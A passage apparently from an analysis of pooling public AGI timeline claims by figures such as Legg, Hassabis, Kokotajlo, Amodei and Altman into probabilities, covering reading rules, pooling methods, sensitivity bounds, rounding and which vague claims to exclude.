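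| Pool by the geometric mean of odds | 82% |

The choice of event affects the average most. Adding Legg's three-to-six-year delay between minimal and full AGI to his median lowers the average by 10 to 16 points, about as much as switching every speaker from the narrow to the wide reading.

Replacing Kokotajlo's curve has nearly as large an effect in the other direction. With a spread of 1, the November range of 35–65% before 2028 becomes 82–95% by the end of 2030. The November range is more recent, but it covers several authors and assumes that nobody holds development back. A pool meant to describe current opinion should use it and note that assumption.

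The effect of the pooling method also depends on the readings. The geometric mean of odds gives 82% with the middle readings, which is close to the plain average. It gives 72% with the wide readings and 98% with the narrow ones, where Hassabis's near-certainty dominates the result.

### Reporting a pooled figure

Readers should be able to trace the published average back to what each person said. That means printing the record of each remark, starting with the exact words, beside the converted number. The number should be labeled "converted" or similar, so nobody quotes Hassabis as giving 86%.

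The converter should write down the reading rules before calculating the average. Otherwise they can easily pick the spread that gives the answer they expect, and in the trial the choice of spread changes the average by 15 points. The rules should cover the value assigned to each probability word, the deadline meant by a bare year, the treatment of ranges, the spread, the pooling method, and which statement counts when someone has made several.

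The result can then be reported as bounds or as a mixture. For the trial pool, the bounds are 71% and 86%. A mixture with equal weight on the three readings gives 79%, and putting more weight on the wide reading of Hassabis, as his past percentages suggest, would lower that figure. Bounds are better for someone deciding whether to act. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 exceeds 75%, not all the readings support it, and the single figure of 79% would hide that. If the threshold is 55%, every reading supports the precaution, and so do the bounds without lognormals.

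Manski takes a similar approach to climate policy, proposing to treat it like insurance instead of relying on a firm prediction (Northwestern University, 2026). For AGI, this would mean judging a plan by how it performs across the whole range of dates.

The sensitivity tests should determine how far to round the forecast. The 79% is exact only for one set of choices, and even "about 80%" fails when all the readings are wide. "Roughly 70% to 85%, depending on how one reads the claims" still holds if the readings change, but not if the event being forecast changes. "More likely than not" holds under more changes, since the average is still about 54% when Amodei's later figures, the wide reading of Hassabis and the longer delay for Legg's full AGI are combined. For 2028, the pool supports at most "about even".

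Rounding this coarsely loses little accuracy. Rounding a perfectly calibrated probability to the nearest ten points adds at most $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to its expected Brier score, and about 0.0008 on average, which is around half a percent of the average score in the tournament. The unrounded figures should stay in the data file so that others can recalculate the pool without accumulating rounding errors.

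Some claims should be left out of the average. Altman's remark that superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" gives a probability between 2% and 55% by the end of 2030, depending on which of the twelve readings is used. Adding him as a fifth speaker would lower the middle average from 79% to between 63% and 74%, almost entirely because of what the converter assumed. But people who hedge may hold different views from people who name dates, and a pool of only firm claims doesn't represent them. The report should therefore list each omitted claim with its wording and the reason for leaving it out.
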